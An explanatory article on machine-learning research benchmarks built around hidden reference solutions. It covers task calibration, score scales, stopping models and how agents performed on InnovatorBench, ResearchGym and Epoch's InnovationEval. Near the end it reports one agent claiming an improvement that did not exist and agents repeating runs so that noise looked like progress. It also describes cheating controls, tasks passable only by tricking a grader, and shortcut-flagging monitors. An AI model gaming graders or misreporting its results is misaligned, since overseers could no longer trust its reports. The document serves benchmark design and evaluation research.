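# Guaranteed feasibility in machine-learning research tasks built around reference solutions

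## How new machine-learning research tasks are built around a known solution

In AI evaluation, a machine-learning research task is a practical problem in building or improving AI models that researchers give to an AI system to see how much of the work it can do alone. The system receives a codebase, data, and usually a few GPUs and a time limit, and must return something a program can score, such as a trained model or a file of predictions. Much of the interest in these tasks comes from the prospect of AI doing AI research, with each generation of systems helping to build the next.

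The people who write a task of this kind have usually solved it already. They hide their working solution, called the reference solution, from the system attempting the task, and use it to test the task and set the scoring scale. Tasks that pass this process can therefore be solved with the resources provided. That assurance, whether stated in the task's text or only implied by the setting, is the feasibility guarantee. Ordinary research has no such guarantee. A researcher's idea may be a dead end, an approach that cannot reach its goal with the time, money and hardware available, and much of the skill of research lies in finding that out early.

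### Agents, benchmarks and contamination

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal and GPUs. To work on a research problem, it writes a training script, runs it, fixes any errors, looks at the results and decides what to try next. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) likewise describes research agents as systems that act by generating and executing code. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common way of scoring, so that people can compare agents. MLE-bench takes its tasks from machine-learning engineering competitions, and AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks drawn from state-of-the-art papers. RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

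Benchmarks become less useful over time, partly because of contamination, in which the agent gets the answer from somewhere other than its own work. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, distinguishes training contamination, in which the answer was in the text the model learned from, from retrieval contamination, in which the agent finds the answer on the web during the test. Blocking the paper that contains the answer prevents neither, since the same information may appear in forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks.

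Both routes matter in practice. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes from its experiments that the exceptional scores of web-searching research agents come at least partly from leaked answers. Training contamination is harder to confirm. The agent in *AIRA_2* (2026) does better on MLE-bench as it gets more computing power, but the paper acknowledges that the reason is hard to determine. Many winning solutions from Kaggle, which hosts the benchmark's competitions, are public, so a longer search may simply give the model more chances to recall one. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls statistical probes for memorised test items noisy and contested. It reports that researchers working on contamination-resistant tests see only one durable fix, building tests from material newer than the model. New tasks are therefore in steady demand.

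### Solved problems and unsolved ones

Designers of new tasks face a dilemma that Abram describes in writing about AI systems for physics. If the problem already has a published solution, the test mostly measures whether the system can find and restate it. If nobody has solved the problem, there may be no correct answer to grade against.

*InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for innovation, also includes only tasks with a known solution. It sorts problems by the state of human knowledge. Solved problems have a known best answer, improvable problems have solutions but no known optimum, and exploratory problems, such as open mathematical conjectures, have no known solution. Most machine-learning problems are improvable. The team kept only this type, on the grounds that solved problems leave no improvement to measure and exploratory ones cannot be graded reliably. It started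 with 197 candidates, mostly from competitions, and removed those that lacked a dataset, a grader, a leaderboard or at least one reference solution, along with those that took too many resources to run. That left 72 tasks, some of them parts of larger ones. Further checks on the graders and some balancing between fields reduced the set to 18.

A private reference solution avoids the dilemma. If a team solves a new problem and tells nobody, the agent can neither look up the answer nor remember it, but the grader still has a result that is known to be good. Abram's own proposal similarly gives the designers knowledge that the agent lacks. It involves using programs to generate problems that are hard to solve and easy to check, in some cases by constructing the answer first and building the problem around it. With a private solution, somebody has to do the research before the test can exist,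 and the solution protects the test only as long as it stays private.

### Calibrating a task

Suppose a team has found a new way to fine-tune a small language model, that is, to train it further on selected examples. The model answers 40% of a set of mathematics questions correctly with the standard recipe and 60% with the team's unpublished method. Turning this result into a benchmark task takes six steps.

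The team first writes a task description that gives the goal, the data, the limits and the form of the submission, but not the method. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay that grew out of work on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, offers a rough test of whether such a description is complete. Two experts who read it should each be able to write a grader, and any submission that passes one grader should pass the other. Bercovich also warns against creating difficulty by deleting words from working instructions until the agent fails, because this removes a fact the agent needs without making the underlying problem harder.

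Next the team solves the task as written. This is a stricter requirement than already having a solution, because the reference solution must start from what the agent will get. In the invented case, the team has to reach 60% from the supplied data on the supplied machine, without using a partly trained model from earlier work. Bercovich puts the rule in terms of privileged information. If the task is to find a fault in a computer system, the reference solution must run the commands that reveal the fault, not just write down a repair the author already knew.

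*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in building a simulated laboratory, where a robot arm carries out 35 experiments in physics and chemistry. Each task is built in five steps: an apparatus, a formal specification, a set of randomly generated instances, a reference solution and a release audit. If the team finds a defect at any step, it repairs the task and reruns the affected steps. The physical quantities that matter are hidden, even from the reference solution, and change with every instance. The reference solution works through the public interface and takes its readings from the instruments. It solves all 30 of the tasks that ask for a specific result, such as the stiffness of a spring. The other five tasks ask for the best design the apparatus allows, and on these it reaches the success threshold on every instance the team used for calibration.

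The third step is to run the reference solution through the grader, and to run something worthless through it as well. Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, reduce this to two conditions that a program can check. Their system makes new coding problems by combining N old ones, so each part comes with a known answer. A combined task enters the benchmark only if

1. each of the N parts still fails its own test in the combined program, and
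2. the joint reference solution passes the grader that will later judge the agents, or $V(\text{reference}) = 1$.

With software bugs, for instance, the program looks for an old version of the codebase that contains all N bugs and confirms that the tests for each bug fail there. Then it applies all the human-written fixes together and confirms that every test passes. The first check excludes tasks that are partly done before the agent begins, and the second excludes tasks whose known solution does not work. EmbodiedLab uses a check similar to the first. For tasks that ask for a specific result, Gao and colleagues computed how often the best fixed guess, made without any experiment, would fall within the tolerance, and found that it does so in 4% of instances on average.

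A grader can pass these checks and still be unfair. If its author builds it backwards from one solution, it may reject other correct ones. Bercovich suggests checking for this by telling an agent the method for once and seeing whether it can then pass. If it still fails, the grader is worth examining more closely.

The team then sets a time limit. If its method needs three hours of training on one GPU, a 24-hour limit leaves room for several failed attempts, while a four-hour limit leaves almost none. But every run costs money, which favors shorter limits. *FML-bench* (2026) requires each validation run to finish within 40 minutes on one GPU, so that an agent can take 100 steps in a few days.

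The remaining two steps are to set the ends of the scoring scale and discard the candidate tasks that fail. The baseline is the result without any clever technique, 40% in the example. The score ceiling is the result that earns full marks, usually the reference solution's or the best human's, here 60%. Many candidates can fail. In its bug-repair tasks, CodeWalk admitted 74% of the candidates with one bug, 25% of those with two and 11% of those with three. In another of its domains, where the agent must supply a formal proof that a program is correct, the second condition can be measured separately. The proof checker accepted the reference proof for 86% of single functions but only 30% of chains of three. A rejected chain may have another valid proof, but nobody looked for one because a benchmark can't use a task without a working reference solution.

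### The score

Tasks measure different things, such as accuracy, error or running time, so designers convert each result to a common scale. The usual conversion is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{reference} - \text{baseline}}$$

In the invented task, an agent that reaches 55% scores (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. One that stays at 40% scores 0, and one that drops to 35% scores −0.25. The formula also works when lower numbers are better. If the baseline has an error of 3.0, the reference solution 2.5 and the agent 2.6, the score is (−0.4) / (−0.5) = 0.8.

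An agent that reached 66% would score 1.3. A score above 1 means the agent beat the reference solution, which is the best result the designers had, not the limit of what is possible. A high score can also come from a flaw in the grader. In *NatureBench* (2026), where agents try to match published results from journals of the Nature family, a second AI model reviews each run for shortcuts, and flagged runs get no score.

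Designers disagree about how to treat scores above 1. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests agents on choosing training settings, limits the fraction described above to between −1 and 1, because it becomes unstable when the reference and the baseline are close together. With a baseline of 59 and a reference of 60, an agent that ends at 56 would score −3, and one such task could dominate an average. However, the upper limit gives an agent that far exceeds the reference the same score as one that equals it. EmbodiedLab reports a related measure for its design tasks, the agent's result divided by the best known value, and does not cap it.

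### InnovatorBench

In *InnovatorBench*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied the whole procedure to research on large language models. Their benchmark has 20 tasks from 14 published papers. The agent may have to filter a training set, design a reward for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or devise a loss function (the quantity to be minimised in training). For each task, the team took the paper's public code, removed the part that implements its central idea, deleted the version history and left the rest in working order. The agent then has to match or beat the paper's results by any method.

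Thirteen annotators calibrated the tasks, spending between three days and two weeks on each. They reran the original paper's method to get the reference score and usually took the baseline from the untrained starting model. They then set a scoring scale, usually linear, that gives the baseline 0 and the reference solution about 80 out of 100. A task qualified only if it reproduced the paper's result and allowed a significant improvement within two days. Time limits range from 5 to 48 hours, and most tasks provide eight large GPUs. The team also adjusted difficulty after seeing agents fail. In one group of tasks, it added helper scripts because even the strongest model could not generate and save training data correctly.

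The agent never sees the reference solution. It can submit its work up to four times, and each time it receives a score and a short description of the result. In one task from the 2026 conference version of *InnovatorBench*, the agent must keep a model's outputs varied during reinforcement learning while raising its accuracy. The hidden reference file for this task contains only two numbers, an accuracy of 0.6 and an entropy (a measure of variety) of 0.21. The agent can also ask for a hint that describes the paper's method, but it then loses part of its final score. The penalty makes sense because an agent that follows the hint is replicating an idea rather than finding one.

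Wu and colleagues switched the hints off for the main results. The best of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 24 points. These 2025 models were well behind those of late 2026, so the average is weak evidence about today's agents. Five of the 80 final scores were above 80 points, which means that on some tasks an agent did better than the paper the task came from. The highest score was GPT-5's 92, for a program that solves visual mathematics problems.

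In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 received the hint at the start, and its average score fell from 24 to 14. Its score rose from 13 to 23 on loss design but fell from 23 to 1 on the five data-augmentation tasks. Wu and colleagues blame coding errors, because the model tried to reproduce the given method exactly and got the details wrong. They say an experienced researcher who follows the hint can earn about 80% of the score, so the solution was feasible for a person even though this agent could not implement it.

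InnovatorBench's reference solutions are hidden from the agent but not private, because the 14 papers behind its tasks are public. The team turned off web search for most tasks so that models could not look the papers up, but this does not remove what a model has already read in training. A model trained on the papers faces an easier test than earlier models that were not.

### Three guarantees

People who call a task solvable may mean any of three things, and the calibration steps support them to different degrees.

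The weakest guarantee is that a valid solution to the task exists. A published result establishes this if it is correct and obeys the task's rules.

Reachability is a stronger guarantee than existence because it requires a solution that fits within the agent's budget. A paper that used a thousand GPUs for a month shows that a solution exists, but it gives almost no evidence that an agent with one GPU and a day could reach it. To establish reachability, the designers have to run their solution under the agent's limits. Even then, the guarantee applies only to someone "who knows exactly what to do", in Bercovich's words. Discovering a solution takes longer than carrying out a known one, and the reference run measures only the time needed to carry it out. The designers have to guess whether the budget also covers the search.

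Attainability is whether an agent can achieve a particular score. On a pass/fail task, it adds nothing to reachability, since the only score is the pass mark. On a task with a sliding scale, it depends on how the ceiling was set. If the ceiling is the score the reference solution achieved within the budget, then a score of 1 is attainable by construction, but this doesn't establish that 1.1 is. In InnovatorBench, the annotators' reruns are evidence that scores up to about 80 are attainable, but they leave open whether the last 20 points are.

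Other ceilings give a weaker guarantee of feasibility. A published record has been reached by someone, but the conditions may have been far more generous than the agent's. A theoretical maximum can be worse still, because it may be out of reach for everyone. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026), which tests agents on optimisation problems, scores results differently depending on whether an upper reference is known. When the best possible value is unknown, a standard optimiser's result scores 0.6, and better results approach 1 without a fixed point at which the task is complete. When an upper reference is known, the scale uses it. That value is 1 for most of the benchmark's molecule-design objectives, but 0.58 for one of them. If the scale had used 1 for that objective too, a perfect result would have appeared to fall 42% short of the maximum.

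EmbodiedLab's design tasks carefully distinguish the best possible result from what can be reached without hidden information. For most of the tasks, Gao and colleagues calculate the best achievable result from the hidden properties of the apparatus, which shows that such a design exists. An agent has to learn those properties by experiment and might never reach that result, so they set the pass mark somewhat lower, for example at 90% of the strongest possible bridge, and confirm that a reference solution without the hidden information reaches it. The electronic filter task is an exception. Its pass mark is based on the best circuit of a standard type, but a computer search over other layouts found much better ones. The best standard circuit achieves only 0.59 of the best known value, so an agent could pass easily with a circuit far below the best known.

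### Why designers insist on solvability

Solvability is one of Bercovich's formal requirements for a good task. The task's author must supply a solution, or at least a convincing argument that one exists within the time and resource limits. The rule is well justified, first because running a correct solution is the most direct way to test a grader. A single wrong sign in the author's own answer can make a grader reject everyone. Bercovich adds that an author who cannot write out the path from the instructions to the accepted answer probably does not understand the task.

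The rule also gives scores a common scale, because the normalised score's denominator depends on the reference result. It matters for training too. Fang and colleagues improved a small model by letting it attempt each CodeWalk task eight times and training it on the successful attempts. An unsolvable task would have used computing power without producing any successful attempts to train on.

But the main argument concerns failure. When no agent solves a task, the designers would like to conclude that the task is beyond current AI. They can do so only if they have excluded the other explanations. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, tested how often that conclusion holds. They examined the production records of the third version of Terminal-Bench, with 639 scored tasks, 28,801 runs and about $106,000 of spending on agents. No agent had honestly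 passed 125 of the tasks. For each of these they looked at three kinds of control run. One submits the reference solution, another submits an empty solution, and in the third an agent tries to pass by any means, cheating included. They combined the controls with logs and review records and then applied a fixed series of checks, with this result:

| Verdict | Tasks | Ground for it |
|---|---|---|
| Certified unsolved candidate | 78 | The reference solution passes and the checks find no other cause of failure |
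| Solvability uncertified | 21 | The records do not establish a working solution |
| Broken reference solution | 14 | The designers' own solution fails |
| Infrastructure-limited | 8 | Technical breakdowns account for at least half of the failures |
| Passable only by exploit | 4 | The only way to pass is to trick the grader |

So more than a third of the zeros did not support the conclusion a leaderboard reader would naturally draw. For example, two tasks both appear on the leaderboard as 0%. On one, agents failed 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (word fragments), while the reference solution passed. On the other, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any real work.

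Low pass rates above zero are no easier to interpret than rates of zero. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also sorted 555 proposed tasks that never entered the benchmark by the main reason for rejection. Agents passed the ambiguous tasks 17% of the time on average and the broken or unstable ones 18% of the time, about what one would expect from sound but difficult tasks.

The audit has limits, which are stated openly in its text. "Certified" means that the reference solution passed every recorded run, but 53 of the 78 tasks had only one. Requiring two recorded runs would leave 25 tasks. One accepted solution does not show that the grader would accept a different correct one, or that the agents failed at the part of the task that was supposed to be hard. Bercovich wrote the essay and co-authored the audit, so they are not independent endorsements of the rule. Terminal-Bench also consists of command-line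 work, where rerunning a reference solution usually takes little compute. Rerunning one for a research task that needs eight GPUs for two days takes far more, so the evidence that such a task is solvable will tend to be thinner.

Designers still need to know that a task can be done if their benchmark is meant to show what agents cannot yet do. However, the checks don't account for tasks that defeat everyone because the idea behind them does not work, which happens all the time in research. Such a task has no passing reference solution, so an audit like this one would class it as broken or uncertified, and the designers would repair it, remove it or set it aside.

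## What knowing that a solution exists changes in a search

When an attempt at a research problem fails, either the researcher looked in the wrong place or there was nothing to find. A feasibility guarantee rules out the second explanation, which would have been a good reason to give up. Banchio and Malladi (2025), in *Rediscovery*, model search in which people know what they can find but not where it is. In their simplest example, homework, a student faces much the same uncertainty as the researcher who first solved the problem, but knows that it has a solution and that the solution uses only material from the class. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who says rival labs can reproduce a result without knowing how it was done because "you have the conviction to know that it's possible".

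### Belief and stopping

Economists study this kind of decision with bandit models, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses between arms with unknown payouts. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analyse a version with two arms. The safe arm pays a known amount, while the risky arm pays out at random times if it is good and never pays if it is bad. Their example is a new drug that is either much better than the established one or little better than a placebo. Doctors become more pessimistic with each patient the drug fails to cure, and the first success shows them that it is the better drug.

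A research project usually needs to succeed only once. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, adapt the model to innovations that may or may not be feasible. In their version there is a single prize, which can be written R, and work costs c per day. A feasible project succeeds at rate λ, so the chance that it has produced nothing after t days is $e^{-\lambda t}$. An infeasible project has certainly produced nothing. If the researcher starts with a belief p that the project is feasible, Bayes' rule gives the belief after t days without success:

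$$p_t = \frac{p\,e^{-\lambda t}}{p\,e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - p}$$

One more day of work brings in about $p_t\lambda R$ on average and costs c, so the researcher should stop when the belief $p_t$ falls to c/(λR). Comparing a single day's expected gain with its cost is enough here because the belief only falls until a success arrives, so later days would be worth even less. The cut-off is lower in the original two-armed model, where a success reveals an arm that will keep producing rewards, which makes it worth experimenting for longer than the immediate return would justify.

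If p = 1, the formula gives 1 at every t. Failure then carries no information about feasibility, and if the first day of work was worthwhile, so is the fiftieth. In the contests that Halac and colleagues study, contestants who see their rivals fail become less confident that the project is feasible, so an organiser can sometimes get more work out of them by hiding the results and splitting the prize among everyone who succeeds. When the innovation is certain to be feasible, hiding the results has no benefit, because rivals' failures can't lower that confidence.

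### Two agents compared

Suppose a feasible project succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a day, or after ten days on average. The prize is worth 100, work costs 2 a day, and the limit is 60 days. The stopping threshold is 2 / (0.1 × 100) = 0.2. If 30% of projects are feasible, the estimated probability that this one is feasible starts at 0.3 and falls to 0.2 after 5.4 days without success, so it is best to stop then.

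Now take two agents with fixed habits. One never stops before the limit, and the other always stops after 5.4 days. On a feasible project, an agent that is willing to work for T days earns $80(1 - e^{-0.1T})$ on average, where 80 is the prize minus the average cost of ten days' work. That comes to 79.8 for the agent that never stops and 33.3 for the one that stops early. On an infeasible project they lose 120 and 10.8. The average payoffs therefore depend on the share of projects that are feasible:

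| Share feasible | Never stop | Stop at 5.4 days | Best stopping time | Payoff at best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −60.1 | 2.5 | 5.4 days | 2.5 |
| 50% | −20.1 | 11.3 | 13.9 days | 16.1 |
| 70% | 19.9 | 20.1 | 22.3 days | 36.6 |
| 90% | 59.8 | 28.9 | 35.8 days | 62.8 |
| 100% | 79.8 | 33.3 | 60 days (the limit) | 79.8 |

On a benchmark where every task is solvable, an agent that never stops early easily beats one that sometimes does. The two perform about equally when 70% of projects are feasible. At 30% the ranking reverses, and the agent that never stops early loses far more than the other gains. Using the full 60 days is the best policy only if more than 99% of projects are feasible, so some stopping rule is worthwhile even when there is only a small doubt about feasibility.

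An agent need not have a fixed habit. A good researcher who knows that a task is solvable will persist, and will be more careful elsewhere. People seem to adjust in this way. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) gave people unsolvable water-jar puzzles after telling them accurately how likely a problem was to be solvable. Participants kept trying for longer when that chance was higher. But a flexible agent and one that never stops both score 79.8 on a benchmark of solvable tasks, so the benchmark can't be used to distinguish them.

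An agent that stops at the best time also abandons some projects that would have worked. Of 1,000 projects in the 30% case, 125 succeed within 5.4 days and the agent drops the other 875. Of those 875, 175 were feasible, or 20%, as the threshold implies. Keller and colleagues also note that the optimal policy in their model sometimes gives up on a good arm. So if someone else later succeeds with an abandoned project, that is weak evidence that dropping it was bad judgement.

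### What the guarantee leaves open

In the model, a guarantee that a solution exists justifies searching indefinitely only if the success rate is high enough. If the rate were 0.01 a day instead of 0.1, a day's work would bring in 1 on average and cost 2, so the project would not be worth starting even with a solution certain to exist.

An agent usually doesn't know its own rate of success either. Suppose the project is certainly feasible, and the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01 per day. Each day without success makes the slower rate more likely. After about 23 days, the expected return on another day falls below its cost, and the agent should stop despite the guarantee. The designers' reference run helps little in estimating the rate, because it leaves out the time needed to find the method.

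The threshold also depends on c, the cost of a day. Many benchmarks set a time limit and don't penalize an agent for using all of it. If c is 0, the threshold is 0, and the agent should continue until the limit however doubtful the project is. A researcher could spend the day on other work, and the value of that work is part of c. In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues studied a game in which staying with one option uses time that could go to another. Players press a button that gives a reward with an unknown probability. They can swap it for a new one at any time, but can never go back. If a button has given a reward on three of four presses, the optimal strategy is to swap it when at least 39 presses remain, because there is still time to find and use a better one, and to keep it when fewer remain. In a benchmark run devoted to one task, an agent has no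 other project to move to, which gives it a reason to persist that doesn't depend on the guarantee.

### Elimination

So far the project has been a single block of work, but a search often goes through several distinct approaches in turn. Knowing that a solution exists then changes what each failure implies about the remaining approaches.

Suppose there are four equally promising approaches, and one trial settles whether an approach works. If exactly one must work, three failures show that the fourth will work. If there is instead a 50% chance that exactly one works and a 50% chance that none does, each approach starts with a 12.5% chance of working. After three failures, the fourth has a 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.5) = 20% chance.

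| Failures so far | Next approach works, with guarantee | Next approach works, without | Any remaining approach works, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Without the guarantee, each failed attempt raises the chance that the next approach will work but lowers the chance that the whole project will succeed. People find it hard to see that both happen. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked 61 students about searches such as looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in one of eight desk drawers. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody gave the correct numbers. Fourteen answered at least one question as if the search were guaranteed to succeed.

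Falk and colleagues made the problem easier by using a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and a letter equally likely to be in any of the ten. As the searcher opens the other eight, the locked drawers make up a growing share of the unopened ones. A third of a new group solved this version. In the example with four approaches, the 50% chance that nothing works is equivalent to four locked drawers, which a feasibility guarantee removes.

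Machine-learning experiments rarely settle whether an approach works, since a good idea can fail because of a bug or a badly chosen learning rate. Suppose a trial of the right approach wrongly fails 20% of the time, and an agent has tried four approaches once each without success. If one of them is guaranteed to work, the agent can be sure that a trial went wrong, so it should look for the mistake. Without the guarantee, if the chance that one of them works was 50% at the start, it is now (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5), or about 17%. Most likely, none of them works, and in ordinary research that may be the finding.

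Banchio and Malladi extend elimination from a short list to a continuous range of designs. Their searcher knows that a design of quality 1 exists somewhere in the range, and that quality changes by at most L per unit of distance. If a test finds quality z, no design closer than (1 − z)/L can reach 1. Worse results therefore eliminate more designs. With L = 4, a result of 0.2 rules out everything within 0.2, while a result of 0.8 rules out only designs within 0.05. An optimal searcher can sweep the range from one end to the other, and the quality it will settle for rises after each disappointing result, because the good design could be in fewer places. In an earlier model of Malladi's, where good designs might not exist, the optimal policies have neither property. The result assumes that the searcher plans for the worst case and knows L, and machine-learning researchers have no such constant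 for training recipes. Still, it explains why a bad result can encourage a searcher who knows a good design exists and discourage one who doesn't.

### An argument for persisting anyway

Ruling out approaches can also justify continuing a search when no solution is guaranteed, which complicates the stopping rule. In the earlier example, there was a 50% chance that any of the four approaches would work. If each trial costs 15 and the prize is worth 100, the first trial alone is a bad bet, because it returns only 12.5 on average. But working through the list takes 3.25 trials on average and costs 48.75, against an expected prize of 50, so the search is just worth starting. Each failure makes the next trial a better bet, so an agent that starts should continue until it succeeds or has tried all four.

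In *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, Benkert and Letina (2024) model a researcher who faces infinitely many approaches, of which at most one works, and costs that rise without limit. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until it succeeds, so on an infeasible project the search never ends. The researcher does less and less in each period, which keeps the rising costs under control. Benkert and Letina contrast this with bandit models, where failures are evidence against the only project available. They warn that an outsider may mistake a rational response to past failures for stubbornness.

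The warning is fair, but the result assumes that effort can shrink towards zero, and a training run has a minimum useful size. A researcher who puts almost no effort into a project has also abandoned it for most practical purposes. Which model fits better depends on whether each failure rules out a single approach or counts against the idea that all the approaches share. If it rules out a single approach, persistence makes sense for longer. If it counts against the shared idea, belief in the project falls much as it does in the bandit model.

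### Dead ends inside solvable tasks

Solvable tasks may still test the skill of giving up, because they contain plenty of dead ends. On InnovatorBench, an agent that tries a new loss function and sees no improvement has to drop it and try something else. Agents do this all the time, and those that persist with a bad idea lose points.

These tasks do test whether an agent knows when to drop a single approach, which means judging that another approach would be a better use of the next hour. Dropping the whole project means judging that no approach is worth the next hour, and that judgement is usually wrong when a solution is guaranteed to exist. The agent also doesn't have to decide when to end the project, because the time limit does that. A scale that runs from a baseline to a reference solution gives no credit for a correct argument that the project cannot work.

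The skills of abandoning a bad method and abandoning a bad project probably overlap, since both require an agent to take its own results seriously. An agent that cannot abandon a bad loss function after ten failed runs is unlikely to abandon a bad project. But success at abandoning bad methods is limited evidence that an agent can also abandon bad projects.

The guarantee also affects the choice between approaches. In the elimination example, after two failures, the third approach has a 50% chance of working with the guarantee and 17% without it. Its expected prize is three times as large with the guarantee, so an agent is right to put more effort into it. Putting that much effort into even a single approach may be excessive when the task might have no solution.

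### How often projects are feasible

The 30% in the example is invented, and a real figure is hard to find. The closest thing to a public record of successes and failures comes from autoresearch, a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, runs a short experiment, keeps the edit if the model improves, and tries again. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that in two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about 3%. The gains carried over to a larger model, which trained 11% faster when Karpathy applied all 20. In another of his runs, on a bigger setup, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, or about 11%, according to Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*.

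In the stopping model, 20 successes in two days are evidence about λ, the rate at which small improvements arrive when there are improvements to find. They provide almost no evidence about p, the probability that a project is feasible, because all 700 edits belonged to one project, which succeeded. An agent that mistakenly used 3% as the value of p would never start a project in the worked example, where the threshold is 0.2.

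A project can be almost certain to succeed even if each edit is unlikely to help. If each edit had an independent 3% chance of helping, the chance of at least one success in 100 edits would be about 95%. Edits in a real run aren't independent, since each builds on the ones already kept and many are variations on one idea, but the calculation shows how much the two rates can differ. A project can also fail even though some of its edits succeed. If Karpathy's goal had been to halve the larger model's training time, the same 20 successful edits would have fallen well short of it.

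Selection also matters. Kahn says the method needs one file to edit, one metric that a program can test and a fixed time for each experiment. Problems like this are more likely than most to yield some improvement, and a run that found nothing would have attracted less attention.

Persistence makes sense under those conditions, and the agent is instructed to persist. According to the notes *karpathy/autoresearch*, the file that guides the agent instructs it to give up on a crash it cannot easily fix, undo any edit that makes the model worse, and never stop. Kahn cites an analyst who says the file also contains a stopping criterion, so accounts of it differ. Continuing is an easy choice when experiments take few resources and a new improvement comes every two or three hours. On a project that might be infeasible and where each day of work is expensive, the same instruction produces the agent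 that loses 60 per project.

To estimate p, someone would have to list projects before their outcomes were known, set a goal and a budget for each, and count those that reached the goal. The estimate would apply only to similar projects with similar resources. A lab that picks safe extensions of known methods would get a higher figure than a more ambitious one.

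## How agents perform on research tasks whose answer is already known

In the stopping model, scores on solvable tasks don't show whether an agent uses the feasibility guarantee or just never gives up on any task. Better evidence comes from how the agent could have learned of the guarantee and what it did when its ideas failed.

### How an agent could learn that a task is solvable

An agent can learn that a task is feasible most directly from the task's text. If a task asks for 60% accuracy, an agent can infer that somebody has probably reached 60%. Many tasks reveal less. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five tasks built from papers that major conferences highlighted in 2025. The agent receives the scores of earlier methods, a results table with blanks for its own scores, and the paper's code with the central method removed. The blanks hint that a solution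 exists, but the earlier scores show only what older methods achieved.

A budget can also suggest that a task is feasible, but only weakly, because people set limits on speculative projects too. One ResearchGym task, for example, allows 12 hours and $10 of model use, and an agent might reason that nobody would set those limits for a task that needs a month.

An agent may also realise that it is taking a test. Since designers usually discard tasks they cannot solve, a task that looks like part of a benchmark is probably solvable, even if its text gives no hint.

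The last channel is training, and it doesn't require the agent to believe anything about the task. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which is why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes programming and mathematics as natural targets for it. In one common form, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

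$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

$r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a positive $A_i$ makes similar attempts more likely in future. Some versions also rescale the result. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Trainers then have a good reason to drop the problem to save computing power, whether it was impossible or only too hard for that model.

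On the remaining problems, giving up always counts as a failure, while carrying on sometimes succeeds, so this kind of training should favor persistence. An attempt that correctly concludes that a problem has no solution earns nothing unless the designers reward that answer. This argument is based on incentives, and experiments would be needed to show how strongly they affect agents on long research tasks.

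A controlled experiment would give one model the same tasks several times, changing only one sentence. One version would state that a solution exists, another would leave this out, and a third might state that only 30% of such tasks have one. Any difference in scores or time spent would be due to the guarantee. Payne and Duggan did roughly this with people and water-jar puzzles. The benchmarks described below had other purposes, so they provide only indirect evidence about the guarantee.

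### Low scores despite a good guarantee

ResearchGym's guarantee that its tasks are feasible is unusually well supported. Garikaparthi and colleagues began with 1,387 papers, cut the list to 90 with automatic filters and chose the final five by hand. They then put each paper's withheld method back into the prepared code and confirmed that its scores came close to the published ones.

An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the supplied baselines in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the original paper's method. On average, the agent produced valid results for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, which are mostly different datasets or settings for the same method. Agents built on two slightly later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were similarly unreliable. All three models date from 2025, so their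 scores are weak evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 could do.

The guarantee can't have inflated the success rate by much here, since there was only one success. The failures are more informative. Performance levelled off after about nine hours, and Garikaparthi and colleagues list impatience among the recurring problems. Wu and colleagues also report impatience on InnovatorBench, where agents needed more than 11 hours to reach their best results. Impatience is usually a mistake on a solvable task with time left, and an agent that fully used the guarantee would show less of it.

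ResearchGym's agent was also overconfident in weak hypotheses. An agent can both stick with a poor idea for too long and, once it drops the idea, conclude too soon that it has done enough.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can develop a training method as good as one that people published recently and the agent has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first version. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each told to develop a new post-training technique (a way of further training an existing model) that beat a strong baseline, using 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The hidden reference method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

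On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the agent reported that it did.

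Both agents struggled to make progress and responded by repeating almost identical training runs. This raises the best score even when the method is useless. Suppose a change has no effect on the average score, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points. An agent that compares its best run with a typical baseline run will therefore appear to have found an improvement.

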